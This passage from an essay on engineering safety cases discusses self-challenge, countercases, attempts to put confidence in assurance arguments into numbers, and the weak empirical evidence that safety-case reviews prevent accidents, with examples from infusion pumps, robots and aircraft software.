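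In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins accept confirmation bias as a credible objection, but reject criticism that assumes engineers only write safety cases at the end of development. Hawkins nevertheless lists late safety cases among the weaknesses of current practice. The two positions are compatible because the method allows engineers to write safety cases late but does not require it.

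His remedy is to make developers challenge their own argument each time they add a level of detail, before they build on it. They can respond to a challenge by:

- rebutting it
- changing the system or the argument
- adding a confidence argument
- adding an argument about operation
- planning to monitor for contrary evidence

In his example, the developers of an infusion pump have listed three hazards. They then find reports of allergic reactions to the material in earlier pumps, a hazard missing from their list. Because the list was incomplete, they have to add this hazard, and they also need a reason to believe that no others are missing.

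Self-criticism is limited because developers who never thought of allergies cannot challenge their argument on that point. Hawkins therefore keeps a separate stage for independent review. Bloomfield and Rushby go further and propose that somebody write a *countercase* arguing that the system is unsafe. Somebody writing one for the robot would have a reason to look for the wettest floor in the building. These remedies are plausible and answer some of the criticism of safety cases for frontier AI, but a developer could still list weak objections to satisfy a reviewer.

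### Whether confidence can be a number

An assessor who has examined every assumption may want to combine the results into one figure. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two simple ways to do so. If an argument needs six independent claims and each has a 95% chance of being true, multiplying the probabilities gives 74% confidence in the conclusion. Adding the six 5% doubts gives a total doubt of 30%, so confidence is at least 70% even if the claims are not independent.

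Both methods give discouraging results for large arguments. If each claim depends on four others, an argument with four levels has 256 claims at the bottom. With 99% confidence in each, multiplying the confidences gives less than 8% confidence in the conclusion, and adding the doubts gives none.

Bloomfield and Rushby concede that such calculations would also give low confidence in modern airliners, which are very safe. They attribute this partly to backups and control systems, which correct many small errors; the calculation doesn't account for these corrections. They use the figures to compare arguments and find weak points, and judge the argument mainly by its logic. Slides from NCC Group (2024), Bloomfield's company, likewise describe the purpose as exploring trade-offs rather than delivering verdicts.

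Other researchers have proposed more elaborate methods. Graydon and Holloway (2016), in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, examined 12 of them at NASA. The proposers of only two had made any empirical assessment. Most had shown that their method gave a plausible answer in one example. When Graydon and Holloway made small changes to such examples, nine of the 12 methods gave implausible answers.

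One of the methods takes weighted averages, which could give wrong results. Suppose an engineer is certain that the robot's sensor works and also certain that the floor is too slippery for the robot to stop in time. With equal weights, the average is 50% confidence that the robot will stop in time, when the right answer is zero.

A single counterexample doesn't prove that a method is useless on average, but Graydon and Holloway point out that its proposers then need experiments or historical studies to show that it helps. They conclude that these methods need further validation before anyone uses them to decide whether to put a critical system into service. Bloomfield and Rushby respond by calculating probabilities only for arguments that are already logically sound. This would exclude the slippery floor, since a claim known to be false would invalidate the argument, but it doesn't show that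 the probabilities for the remaining arguments are accurate.

Calculated risks are also hard to check when accidents are rare, but comparisons between them can be more reliable than the individual estimates. The robot's manufacturer may not know how often people step in front of the robot, but if that number is the same at both speeds, it cancels out when an engineer compares the risk at 2 metres a second with the risk at 1.5.

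### Whether such reviews make systems safer

There is little direct evidence that safety cases, or reviews of them, prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues support using safety cases but describe the empirical evidence for their value as weak. The main study of their effectiveness, which NASA published in 2017, relied on existing literature and on interviews in which practitioners assessed their own work. Habli and colleagues consider reports of successful large projects little more than detailed anecdotes.

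The lack of evidence does not show that safety cases fail. Habli and colleagues cite work by safety researcher Andrew Rae and his co-authors on how hard it is to measure whether any safety activity works. Companies keep their safety cases confidential, and none will pay to develop the same system twice with different methods. A fair study would also have to compare safety cases with alternatives such as detailed technical standards, because money spent on one is not available for the other.

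Habli and colleagues outline a study of aircraft software that would compare a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log and the documents that DO-178C requires. Researchers would first ask whether each approach improved engineers' understanding of how the software could contribute to hazards, then count safety events over five years. They might learn very little from the count. If one group had ten events and an equally large group with safety cases had five, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

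They also suggest that the benefit may depend on how new the system is. A more rigorous argument might make little difference to the software for an ordinary aircraft brake, which engineers understand well, but might reduce incidents with software that taxis an aircraft without a pilot. Too much formal notation could even do harm by making the argument harder to discuss.

Testing whether a review finds false assumptions would be cheaper than testing whether it prevents accidents. Researchers could plant false constants in a safety case, such as a friction value from the wrong kind of floor, and count how many of these errors reviewers find with and without a method such as Assurance 2.0. If reviewers using the method found 16 of 20 and the others found 8, the method would have helped them detect bad assumptions, whether or not it also prevented accidents.
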